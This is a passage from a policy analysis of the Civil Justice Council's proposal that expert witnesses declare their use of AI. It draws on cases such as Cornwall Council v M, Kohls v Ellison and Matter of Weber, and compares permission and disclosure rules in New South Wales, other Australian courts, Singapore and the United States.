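Bond Solon also heard from fewer than 2% of the UK's expert witnesses. *Groundbreaking research finds 31,000 expert witnesses working in UK* (Hilborne, 2026) reported on research for the Expert Witness Institute, which estimated that 7,500 of those 31,000 people do the work regularly. Most respondents (454) worked in the civil courts, which makes the survey relevant to the CJC's proposal, but 71% worked in healthcare. Only 26 were engineers and 7 were accountants, so the survey shows very little about how those professions use AI.

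Respondents also seem to have decided for themselves what counted as AI. Among the experts who answered yes, one mentioned Google searches, another noted that AI now runs in the background of spelling checkers and calendars, and a third wrote, "I have not used it, but I am sure I will." Some of the 419 experts who answered no presumably use the same search engines and spelling checkers, so the 20% partly reflects what experts call AI.

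One expert commented that they had occasionally used ChatGPT to draft paragraphs of reports. Another typed bullet points while interviewing parents and had AI turn them into sentences. A third, under time pressure from lawyers, tried AI on a large batch of late documents and decided it was probably not an appropriate tool for experts.

At least two respondents already disclose their use of AI. One includes a standard paragraph in every report that lists the tools and their uses, from transcription to statistics, and states that AI wrote none of the opinions. The other puts AI answers on side issues in an appendix, with the question and the date. The appendix could be more useful to an opposing party, because it shows what the expert asked.

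### Cornwall Council v M

The family court in Truro heard Cornwall Council v M (EWFC 306) in September 2026. The council had applied for care orders for three children, and the court had already found that their parents had subjected the two older ones to extensive physical abuse. The father was likely to be deported and wanted relatives abroad to raise the children. An independent social worker, instructed as an expert, assessed the parents and the relatives who might become carers. She submitted five reports and used Microsoft Copilot to help write them.

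Her first report didn't mention AI. According to The Transparency Project, she answered questions about it in the second, saying that she had used Copilot in a limited way and not for her professional analysis. She also said that she had reviewed her reports and took full responsibility for them. But later reports contained sentences that appeared to be Copilot's replies to her. One described "this version" as "about half the length" and "more likely to withstand cross-examination". The Transparency Project infers that she hadn't read these reports through before submitting them.

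The judge accepted the use of AI for transcription and grammar, and called improving language and presentation a low-risk use. The judge also noted that Copilot was a closed, secure tool that would not publish text typed into it.

The leftover sentences suggest something more than that. Halving the length of an assessment means deciding what to leave out, and in a report about whether a relative could look after a traumatised child, the missing half might contain the detail that matters. The remark about cross-examination is also troubling in a report from an expert who has no side to defend. The remark alone doesn't show whether she asked for a version that would stand up better in court or Copilot offered one unprompted.

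Family courts follow the Family Procedure Rules, not the CPR, so the CJC's declaration would not apply to a case like this and the judgment does not bind a civil court. The judge thought AI could fall under paragraph 9.1(c) of the family courts' practice direction on experts (PD 25B), which requires experts to account for third-party involvement. On that reading, family experts already had to disclose some AI use, even without a specific rule on AI.

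According to So, the judge found that AI had influenced a significant part of her evidence, so he could not give it the considerable weight that an independent social worker's conclusions usually carry against those of the council's own social workers. Courts commission independent social workers, despite the delay and expense, because their conclusions carry that weight. In this case the court had accepted the delay and expense but could rely on the evidence much less than it had expected.

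If this had been a civil case under the CJC's proposal, what the judge found would have required a declaration. The declaration might not have prevented the problem, because the social worker had already given an account of her AI use and it did not prepare anyone for what turned up in the later reports. A rule that let her repeat a general assurance each time would have changed nothing.

A fuller declaration could have helped. If she had declared that she gave Copilot her draft assessment of one relative and asked for a shorter version, the lawyers for the father, the council or the children could have asked for the longer draft and compared the two. As it was, they could tell she had used AI only because she had carelessly left the stray sentences in. Without those sentences, the reports would have looked like her own work, and only a declaration would have shown that they were not entirely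 hers.

### Kohls v Ellison

The Civil Justice Council's interim report used an American case, Kohls v Ellison, as a warning about experts. Minnesota had banned some deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) intended to harm a political candidate or influence an election. A comedian and a state legislator argued that the ban violated free speech and asked a federal court to suspend it. The state's Attorney General responded with declarations from two professors, the equivalent of expert reports in England. One of the professors was Jeff Hancock, who runs Stanford University's Social Media Lab.

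Hancock's declaration is dated 1 November 2024. On 15 November, according to Dechert, the other side asked the court to exclude it. They had looked up a study he cited on deepfakes and political attitudes. Law360's *Stanford AI Expert Reamed For Erroneous AI-Generated Brief* reports that he had given a title, journal, year and link, but the link didn't work and the article didn't exist.

Hancock disclosed only then that he had used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help with the draft. He admitted that two of the articles he cited did not exist and that he had named the wrong authors for a third. According to Law360's *4 Do's And Don'ts For Trial Lawyers Using Generative AI* (2025), Hancock had typed "cite" in brackets as a reminder to add references later. GPT-4o replaced the reminders with references, and he didn't notice. He had meant to cite an article of his own in one of those places.

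One lesson in *Why you must verify AI-generated content in your expert report* (Mosby, 2026) is that experts shouldn't assume they will spot errors "by eye" just because they know the subject. Hancock knew this literature well, which may have made the false references look more familiar to him. He usually checked citations with reference software when he wrote academic articles, but did not do so for the court.

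Judge Laura Provinzino of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota excluded his whole declaration in her *Kohls v. Ellison* order of 10 January 2025. She accepted that he had made an honest mistake and did not blame him for using AI for research. But he had signed the declaration under penalty of perjury, and she wrote that citing invented sources "shatters his credibility with this Court". She admitted the other professor's declaration. Because this was an early hearing on a temporary order, she assessed the experts' competence, knowledge and credibility and did not apply the full test for expert evidence at trial.

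The Attorney General had asked to replace the declaration with a corrected one. The plaintiffs' lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2024) objected that the request came 26 days late. They also argued that Hancock could not have edited the draft "extensively", as he claimed, and still left in citations to articles that did not exist. The judge called his explanation plausible but excluded his evidence, so she didn't need to rule on the late request.

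The court excluded Hancock's whole declaration, which was a heavy penalty for three bad references. He stood by the statements they were meant to support, and nobody disputed that he was qualified to make them. *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions to Exclusion* (Dyer, Karim and Park, 2025) concludes from a few American examples that larger oversights bring larger penalties. Kohls fits that pattern only if an oversight counts as larger when it was easier to avoid. Hancock could have avoided his by searching for each title, which would have taken a few minutes.

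Hancock would have had to make the CJC's declaration, because GPT-4o helped to draft the text and supplied some of the evidence cited in it. He didn't know that the references were false, so he could not have declared that, but he could have declared that he used GPT-4o for a first draft. The Attorney General's lawyers would have been the first to read the declaration. They told the court they had no idea that the references were fake. If they had known about the AI draft, they would have had a good reason to look up every source before filing.

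The declaration could therefore have prevented the error, especially if Hancock had needed to describe his checks. The judge similarly suggested that lawyers may now have to ask their witnesses whether they used AI and what they did to verify its output.

It would have helped the other side much less, since they found a false reference within two weeks without being told anything about AI. Kohls is a good reason to check references, but a weaker reason to tell an opponent about AI use than the interim report suggests.

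### Matter of Weber

The Surrogate's Court of Saratoga County, New York, which deals with estates and trusts, decided Matter of Weber in October 2024. Property in the Bahamas had passed into a trust after the beneficiary's father died. According to Whittaker, in *Garbage in, garbage out*, the beneficiary argued that the trustee should have sold the property and that keeping it had lost him money. His expert calculated how much the proceeds would have earned if the trustee had sold early and invested them, and used Copilot to cross-check the calculation.

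This came out in the expert's testimony. He could not remember what he had typed into Copilot, identify the sources it had used or explain how it had reached its answer. He insisted that people in his field generally accepted the use of such tools for expert reports, but could not name a publication that supported him.

The court then tried Copilot itself. On three of its own computers, it asked what $250,000 invested in the Vanguard Balanced Index Fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth at the end of January 2021. It got three different answers:

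| Court computer | Copilot's answer |
|---|---|
| First | $949,070.97 |
| Second | $948,209.63 |
| Third | A little over $951,000 |

The highest and lowest answers differed by about $2,800, or 0.3%. The court acknowledged that the differences were small but thought that any variation cast doubt on Copilot's reliability as a source of evidence.

The fund's percentage gain or loss is known for each of the 193 months, so a spreadsheet that applies each month's change in turn to the $250,000 will give the same answer every time. A chatbot might instead estimate an average yearly return, and a change of only about 0.02 percentage points in that average is enough to produce the whole gap over 16 years.

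The court put too much emphasis on the variation, though. Two human valuers can easily differ by more than 0.3% on the price of a house, and a court can still use their evidence because each can explain their figure. Nobody could explain Copilot's figures. Even three identical answers would have proved little, since all three might have ignored the fund's fees or taxes, and nobody had testified whether the expert's Copilot check included them.

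The court refused to accept the AI calculations without evidence that they were reliable. It also held that a lawyer who wants to use AI-generated evidence must disclose the use of AI, and that the court should hold a hearing on whether to admit the evidence. These rulings did not decide the case, because the court found that the trustee had not breached her duty and so owed no damages.

The expert might not have had to make the CJC's declaration. If he had already finished his calculation when Copilot produced a similar figure, AI did not generate anything in his report, though it may still have influenced it. If he kept a figure he had doubted because Copilot's was similar, or told the court that the check made his figure more reliable, he relied on Copilot and would have had to declare it. If he looked at Copilot's answer and did nothing with it, he probably had nothing to declare on the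 narrow reading of "influenced".

That result is awkward because a declaration would have been especially useful here. The expert had forgotten his prompt by the time he testified. If he had written a declaration alongside his report, he would have had to record what he asked and what Copilot answered. The other side could then have repeated the calculation on a spreadsheet and settled the point before the hearing. Without his prompt, the court had to write its own. It could show that Copilot gave inconsistent answers to a similar question, but it could not test the check the expert had made.

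An expert who has to confirm in writing that AI was appropriate for a calculation may well use a spreadsheet instead, though the disclosure would not have made Copilot suitable for the job. The rule committee could remove the doubt about cases like Weber by stating that experts must declare an AI check if they offer it as a reason to trust their evidence.

### Newer cases in England and Texas

There appears to be no comparable English civil judgment yet about an expert's use of AI. English courts do see other AI errors. A barrister's running list, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), had reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October. But fake citations are much easier to spot than AI-written opinions, and a claim that settles before trial produces no judgment. The lack of English civil cases is therefore weak evidence that experts there are using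 AI well.

Carelessness or direct questioning exposed the AI use in Cornwall, Kohls and Weber. An expert who deletes the chatbot's remarks, checks the references and is never cross-examined would be much harder to catch, so the published cases probably over-represent sloppy work. They also can't show how often AI changes an expert's opinion without leaving a trace.

A dispute in Texas in September 2026 shows how revealing an expert's prompts can be. Victims of an explosion at the Watson Grinding factory were suing the manufacturer 3M. The victims' lawyers said 3M's expert had used ChatGPT to create more than 80% of his report, according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*. One of his prompts read: "Show how 3M is 0% at fault for the explosion at Watson Grinding."

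How an expert prompts AI matters more than the percentage of the report it is used for. An expert could use AI for most of a report while asking it neutral questions, or tell it which conclusion to reach in a single paragraph.

The CJC's declaration would clearly cover a report written this way, but it might not expose the bias. An expert could truthfully write, "I used ChatGPT to draft sections 3 to 7 and checked the facts against the documents," and leave out what they had asked it to show. An opponent who read that would know to ask for the prompts, but might never see them in a small claim with one set of written questions and no cross-examination. The committee could address this by requiring experts to declare whether they had asked AI to support a particular conclusion, without making them hand over every log.

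## Whether a declaration works better than prior permission or no special rule

Courts regulate experts' use of AI in three main ways. Some require an expert to get the court's permission before using AI. Others let the expert use AI without permission but require them to disclose it in the report, as the CJC recommends. The rest have no special rule about AI and rely on experts' general duties, such as honesty and independence. England and Wales will rely on general duties until the Civil Procedure Rule Committee acts.

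### Permission in New South Wales

New South Wales has the strictest of the Australian rules. Its Supreme Court's Practice Note SC Gen 23, issued in its present form on 28 January 2025, bars experts from using generative AI to "draft or prepare the content of an expert report" without leave (the court's permission). The state's District Court adopts the same rules in its *Generative AI Practice Note* (2024), which reproduces them in full.

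An expert's application for permission must explain:

- what the expert wants the AI to do, and the benefit of using it
- which program and version the expert will use, and whether it is open-source or closed-source or has privacy settings
- which documents the expert will put into it

If the court agrees, the expert must state in the report which parts relied on AI, and name the program and version. The expert must also annex a record of the prompts and settings, unless the court decides this would be too bulky or unnecessary, and any professional code that covers their use of AI.

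New South Wales therefore requires disclosure as well as permission. Under the CJC's proposal, the accountant with 1,200 scanned invoices could start work at once and add one paragraph to the report declaring the use of AI. In New South Wales, if the software were generative AI, the accountant would first have to apply to the court for permission, identify the scans and explain the benefit of using the software to read them.

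The rule is narrower than the CJC's in one respect, because it covers only generative AI. It might not cover a valuation model trained on past house sales, which the CJC's declaration could. The practice note lets people use AI to summarise documents, but it doesn't settle whether an expert who relies on such a summary has used AI to prepare the report's content.

Chief Justice Andrew Bell defended the practice note in December 2024. According to Lawyers Weekly's *Not a substitute*, he was most concerned about hallucinations and said the court would not tolerate inaccuracy or laziness. The risk of hallucinations is a good reason to make people check references, but a weaker reason to make experts ask permission, because a program can still invent a reference after a judge has approved its use.

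Bell opened a review a year later in the Supreme Court of New South Wales' *Statement regarding use of Gen AI* (2025), which invited lawyers to comment. The practice note was still under review on 9 June 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a list of Australian court guidance from the UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession. In September, *Learned Friend or just a Large Language Model?* (Williams, Roe and colleagues, 2026) described the permission rule as current. The state's courts appear not to have published how many experts have asked for permission or how many received it. Without those figures, it is hard to know whether the rule prevents careless uses of AI, discourages useful ones or leads experts not to disclose their use.

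### Courts that ask for less

The Federal Court of Australia already has a rule much like the one the CJC wants. According to Williams and colleagues, anyone who uses generative AI to prepare an expert report or other evidence must disclose at the start of the document where and how they used it. For most other documents, disclosure is required only if the court tells people to make it. Under the court's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Practice Note (GPN-AI)*, an expert report should also contain the expert's own opinion and reasoning, so disclosing that an opinion came from AI would not make it acceptable as the expert's.

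Victoria does not require a statement about AI use. Its Supreme Court can ask for more information about a document prepared with AI, and whoever filed it must be ready to identify the AI-generated parts and explain how they verified them. Western Australia's guidelines are similar but ask experts to consider carefully whether they should disclose AI use anyway.

Singapore's courts issued a guide for court users in 2024. Burges Salmon's *Use of AI in preparing court documents consultation* notes that the CJC's interim report used Singapore as its example of a place that neither prohibits the use of AI nor requires an upfront statement about it. *Integrating AI Into NSW Expert Reports*, a comparison by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, also lists Singapore as requiring neither permission nor disclosure.

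The guide does contain some special rules, though. Court users must explain their use of AI if the court asks, and may not use generative AI to produce evidence they want to rely on. The guide appears to have no separate provision for experts. Read literally, the ban on generated evidence could cover an AI-written passage in an expert's report, which the CJC would allow if the expert declared it. Queensland relies more completely on general duties. Its Supreme Court's practice direction is about the accuracy of references in submissions, and Williams and colleagues list it as not addressing AI in expert reports.

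| Court or proposal | Does the expert need permission? | What must the expert disclose? |
|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | Yes | The parts that relied on AI, the program and version, and usually the prompts |
| Federal Court of Australia | No | Where and how the expert used generative AI |
| CJC proposal | No | AI that generated or influenced the substance, in enough detail to test the evidence |
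| Victoria | No | Nothing unless the court asks |
| Singapore | No | Nothing unless the court asks |

### The proposed reliability test in the United States

American federal courts have considered a different kind of rule, which would test whether AI evidence is reliable. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence already requires an expert witness's evidence to help the court, rest on sufficient facts or data, and come from reliable methods reliably applied to the case.

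Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same four requirements to machine-generated evidence that a party offers "without an expert witness" (quoted in Law360). The output of basic scientific instruments would be exempt. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (2026) gives the example of an AI diagnostic report concluding that a doctor missed a diagnosis. At present, a patient's lawyers might try to present that report directly to the jury to avoid the questions a human expert would face.

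The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 for comment, with the Department of Justice dissenting. Comments closed on 16 February 2026. On 7 May, the committee decided not to send the proposal to the next stage, according to Furman (2026) in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. Any version of the rule was then more than three years from taking effect at the earliest, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). The committee planned a small conference for autumn 2026 to gather more views, and appears not to have advanced the rule since.

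Rule 707 would not have applied to the experts in Kohls or the Texas explosion case, because they were human witnesses. It also couldn't replace disclosure, because a judge can't assess the reliability of an AI program without knowing that an expert used it.

A reliability test would probably also do less in an English civil court than in an American one. American judges use Rule 702 partly to keep weak evidence away from juries. In England, a judge usually decides a civil case alone and has to read the evidence to decide whether to exclude it. The judge can often achieve much the same result as excluding it by giving unreliable evidence little weight.

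LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called Rule 707 redundant, arguing that the existing rules on experts can already handle sophisticated computer analysis. According to Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses' use of AI* (2026), the CJC's working group considered a similar argument about witness statements but still favoured disclosure for experts.

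### Why the CJC did not require permission

The final report did not recommend that parties apply for permission to use AI, but published accounts of it give no reasons. The interim report suggests some possible ones. The working group wanted civil courts to use new technology "to maximum advantage" to improve access to justice and reduce costs, while maintaining confidence in the rule of law. An application to court would add cost before the expert had done any work. In its response to the Civil Justice Council, APIL thought that even a declaration would conflict with Britain's "pro-innovation approach" to AI where a named lawyer is responsible for the document. Requiring permission would be more restrictive than requiring a declaration.

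Prior permission is also difficult because of timing. A claimant in a personal injury case usually gets a medical report before starting the claim, when there is no judge to ask. New South Wales has had to make an exception for similar cases. In professional negligence and some workplace injury claims, the party asks for permission to rely on a report prepared with AI at the first directions hearing, where the judge plans the case. By then the expert has already used AI, so the court is in effect deciding what to do about a disclosure.

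Permission would be easier to fit into other English cases, because a party already needs the court's permission to use an expert, and the judge could ask about AI at the same hearing. But the expert may not have seen the evidence by then. Suppose the accountant gets permission to use a program that reads typed invoices, then finds that 500 of the invoices are handwritten. If another program reads handwriting better, the accountant may have to go back to court before using it.

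The judge would also decide before the AI had produced anything, when nobody could know that the program would misread 2 of the first 100 invoices checked. A declaration comes with the finished report, so it can include the results of the expert's checks.

### Letting opponents test the evidence

The best argument for disclosure is that it gives opponents information they need to test an expert's evidence. They don't always get it through experts' general duties, as the example of the engineer's crack-measuring software showed. Opponents could ask for it, but only if they thought to.

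Judges could solve part of that problem by including a standard question in any order permitting expert evidence, requiring every expert to say whether AI affected the substance of the report. This would work much like the CJC's declaration, but only in cases where the judge remembered to include the question. A general rule would also cover the small cases in which lawyers and judges have the least time to think about AI.

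Disclosure helps only if somebody can use it. When both sides share a single expert, no opposing expert will read the declaration and notice that the software was unsuitable. The parties can send written questions, but they may not know what to ask. For example, a landlord and a tenant sharing a surveyor over a £6,000 repair bill are unlikely to know that the crack-measuring software performs badly on photographs taken at dusk, so the surveyor would have to explain this limitation in the declaration.

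Critics can reasonably object that experts will copy stock declarations from one report to the next. Experts already copy their statement of truth, so many would probably copy an AI declaration too. A stock sentence such as "I used AI appropriately and checked its output" would not help anyone test the report it appears in.

The rule committee could reduce this problem by asking for facts that change from case to case. Stock wording can't include the accountant's two errors of £18 and £240, for example. New South Wales goes further and makes experts annex their prompts, which are much harder to copy from an old case. But six weeks of prompts might fill hundreds of pages, so a short account in the report is usually more useful.

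Another objection is that declarations will cause expensive disputes about AI. *Federal Court rules on cost impacts of AI use* (Carolino, 2026) describes an Australian case in which a judge cancelled a hearing to allow time to verify AI summaries of more than 7,500 documents. Similar delays could follow in England if an expert declared that AI had summarised the evidence and that nobody had checked the summaries.

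That cost would come from the unchecked summaries, though, and staying silent about them would only hide the problem. If an error in them came out at trial, the parties might have to adjourn with barristers, witnesses and a judge already in the room. An early declaration lets them deal with the problem more cheaply.

Some disputes would still waste money. A defendant facing a £5,000 claim might spend £3,000 arguing about an AI literature search that made no difference to the expert's opinion. Judges can refuse disproportionate questions and order the losing side to pay for pointless ones. But they would have to do so consistently, or a wealthy party could use every declaration as an excuse to run up the other side's costs. No court appears to have published figures comparing these costs with what early disclosure saves.

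### Keeping experts on an equal footing

Carolino reports that the CJC also wants disclosure to create a level playing field. If both experts must declare their use of AI, neither should lose credibility for being more open than the other. This assumes that both comply. The interim report accepted that people might ignore a requirement to make a declaration, according to Legal Futures' *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements*.

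An honest expert could then be worse off than a dishonest one, and experiments on trust suggest that this is a real danger. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann reported 13 experiments in which participants consistently placed less trust in people and organisations that disclosed using AI than in those that didn't. These included professors, analysts, managers and investment funds. Students, for example, trusted a professor about 16% less if he or she disclosed using AI for grading.

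Disclosing AI use reduced trust even when disclosure was compulsory, so a court rule might not protect honest experts from that loss. The loss was smaller among participants who liked technology or thought AI was accurate. But trust fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use than when the user disclosed it, so an expert who expects to be found out does better to declare it.

These experiments were not about judges or expert witnesses. A judge reads the whole report, sees what the expert checked, hears arguments from both sides and has to give reasons that an appeal court can examine. That should make the judge less likely to react to the word "AI" alone, although judges have prejudices too. In one way, court may be worse for an honest expert than the experiments suggest, because the opposing barrister has an incentive to make the AI use sound sinister.

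Lower trust is sometimes justified. A judge should trust a prognosis less if the expert copied it from a chatbot. The experiments measured whether trust fell, but not whether it fell too far. A useful declaration would help a judge distinguish careless use of AI from careful use, instead of leading the judge to discount both kinds of report equally.

Ordinary people, however, don't automatically condemn a professional for following AI. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to act as jurors. Each read about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI system's treatment advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants were less likely to hold the doctor liable for accepting the advice than for rejecting it.

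That study applies only weakly to expert declarations. Its participants decided whether a doctor had treated a patient reasonably, not whether to believe an expert's evidence, and juries are rare in English civil cases. No published experiment appears to have tested how judges weigh otherwise identical expert reports with and without an AI declaration. Researchers could run one fairly easily by giving several hundred judges the same surgeon's report and varying only the declaration, with one version describing careful checks.

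The temptation to hide AI use depends on the chance of detection. Suppose declaring AI use would reduce the weight of an expert's evidence by 10%, while getting caught hiding it would leave the evidence with no weight. An expert who cared only about winning would do better to hide it whenever the chance of detection was below 10%. Now suppose a compulsory rule also put the expert's career at risk, and the expert considered that five times as bad as losing the evidence. Getting caught would then be six times as bad as before, and the expert would do better to hide AI use only if the chance of detection was below about 1.7%.

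Real experts don't think only about winning, and nobody knows the true percentages. But the calculation shows how a rule can help even if it makes concealment no easier to detect. It also shows a weakness of prior permission, which exposes honest experts to the extra work and delay of a court application, and perhaps a refusal. If detection remains just as unlikely, more experts will be tempted to say nothing. The objection that disclosure punishes honest people therefore applies more strongly to permission than to a declaration.

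General duties don't avoid the problem, since they often let an expert leave AI use out of the report lawfully.

The CJC could later check compliance by asking experts, in an anonymous survey, whether AI had influenced the substance of their most recent report, and comparing their answers with the declarations in a random sample of reports. If 20% said yes but only 5% of the sampled reports contained a declaration, many experts would be either hiding their use or misunderstanding the rule. The 2025 Bond Solon survey couldn't be used for this comparison because it counted experts who had used AI in their role, not reports that AI had affected.

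Even if every expert complied with a declaration rule, the rule would not make them equally equipped. One side may be able to afford software that analyses a million transactions, while the other can pay an accountant to sample only 500. With a declaration, the poorer side would know about the difference but still might not have the money for similar analysis. A judge deciding whether to permit the software could, for instance, require the richer side to let the other expert use it too. A judge could also consider such an order after a declaration, but by then one expert may have been using the software for months.

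### Protecting independent judgment

Disclosure does least to protect an expert's independent judgment, which Mrs Justice Joanna Smith saw as the main thing at risk. A surgeon who would be embarrassed to declare "I copied the prognosis from a chatbot" might work it out properly instead. Other experts might feel that declaring the copying makes it acceptable.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, describes an experiment that shows how this second reaction can happen. Advisers helped other people estimate the value of coins in a jar, which the advisers could see more closely. Some advisers earned more if the other person's estimate was high, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. Those advisers suggested about $20 on average when their conflict of interest was secret, but about $24 when they had to disclose it. The people they advised discounted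 the advice too little, so disclosure made their estimates worse.

Advisers may have exaggerated more because they felt they had given fair warning, or because they expected the listener to discount their advice. An expert who declares AI use could reason similarly and leave the checking to the opponent. But the experiment involved jars of coins, not AI, and the people receiving advice could not open the jar and count. An opposing accountant can often compare an AI's figures with the invoices. The result is a stronger reason not to let disclosure replace the expert's own checks than to abandon disclosure.

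A declaration can also describe an expert's method accurately without showing that the expert exercised any judgment. Suppose a psychiatrist writes, "I asked AI to compare the claimant's symptoms with the diagnostic criteria, read its answer and agreed with it." Even if this is true, the court doesn't know whether the psychiatrist spent two hours or ten seconds thinking about the answer.

Prior permission has the same limitation, because a judge may approve the software and its version without learning how hard the psychiatrist will think six months later. General duties require independence but don't alert the other side that the diagnosis needs a closer look. A declaration is still an improvement in this respect, because the other side can ask which of the AI's points the psychiatrist rejected, and why.

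Live questioning would test whether experts have thought independently better than any written declaration. When the two experts meet to narrow their disagreements, a psychiatrist who understands the diagnosis should be able to defend it without going back to the chatbot. The judge can also test this in court. In smaller cases with no live evidence, the expert could explain in the report why the obvious alternative diagnosis is wrong. A chatbot could write that explanation too, so it wouldn't prove independent thought, but it would give the other side specific reasoning to challenge.

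### When permission would be worth the trouble

Permission has one clear advantage over a declaration in that it comes before the expert uses AI, which matters most when the harm can't be undone. If the psychiatrist uploads a claimant's therapy notes to a public chatbot, a declaration three months later won't make them private again. A judge in New South Wales would see from the application which documents the psychiatrist planned to upload and could refuse permission.

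A separate confidentiality rule in New South Wales bars anyone from putting certain protected material, such as documents produced under a subpoena, into generative AI unless the material stays in a controlled system, is used only for that case and does not train the AI. Published accounts of the CJC's final report mention no similar condition for experts, who would have to rely on data protection law, their instructions and other duties of confidence.

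The same advantage applies to physical evidence. An engineer might want to use AI to decide where to cut open the only surviving piece of a failed machine. A cut in the wrong place may destroy evidence the other side needs, so the parties should argue about whether to use AI for this before anyone cuts.

These are good reasons to require permission in particular cases, but they don't justify an application every time an accountant wants AI to help with invoices. Judges can already attach directions when they permit expert evidence. They could let experts use AI subject to a declaration in most cases, and require permission before an expert uploads highly sensitive records, such as therapy notes, or lets AI guide a destructive test.
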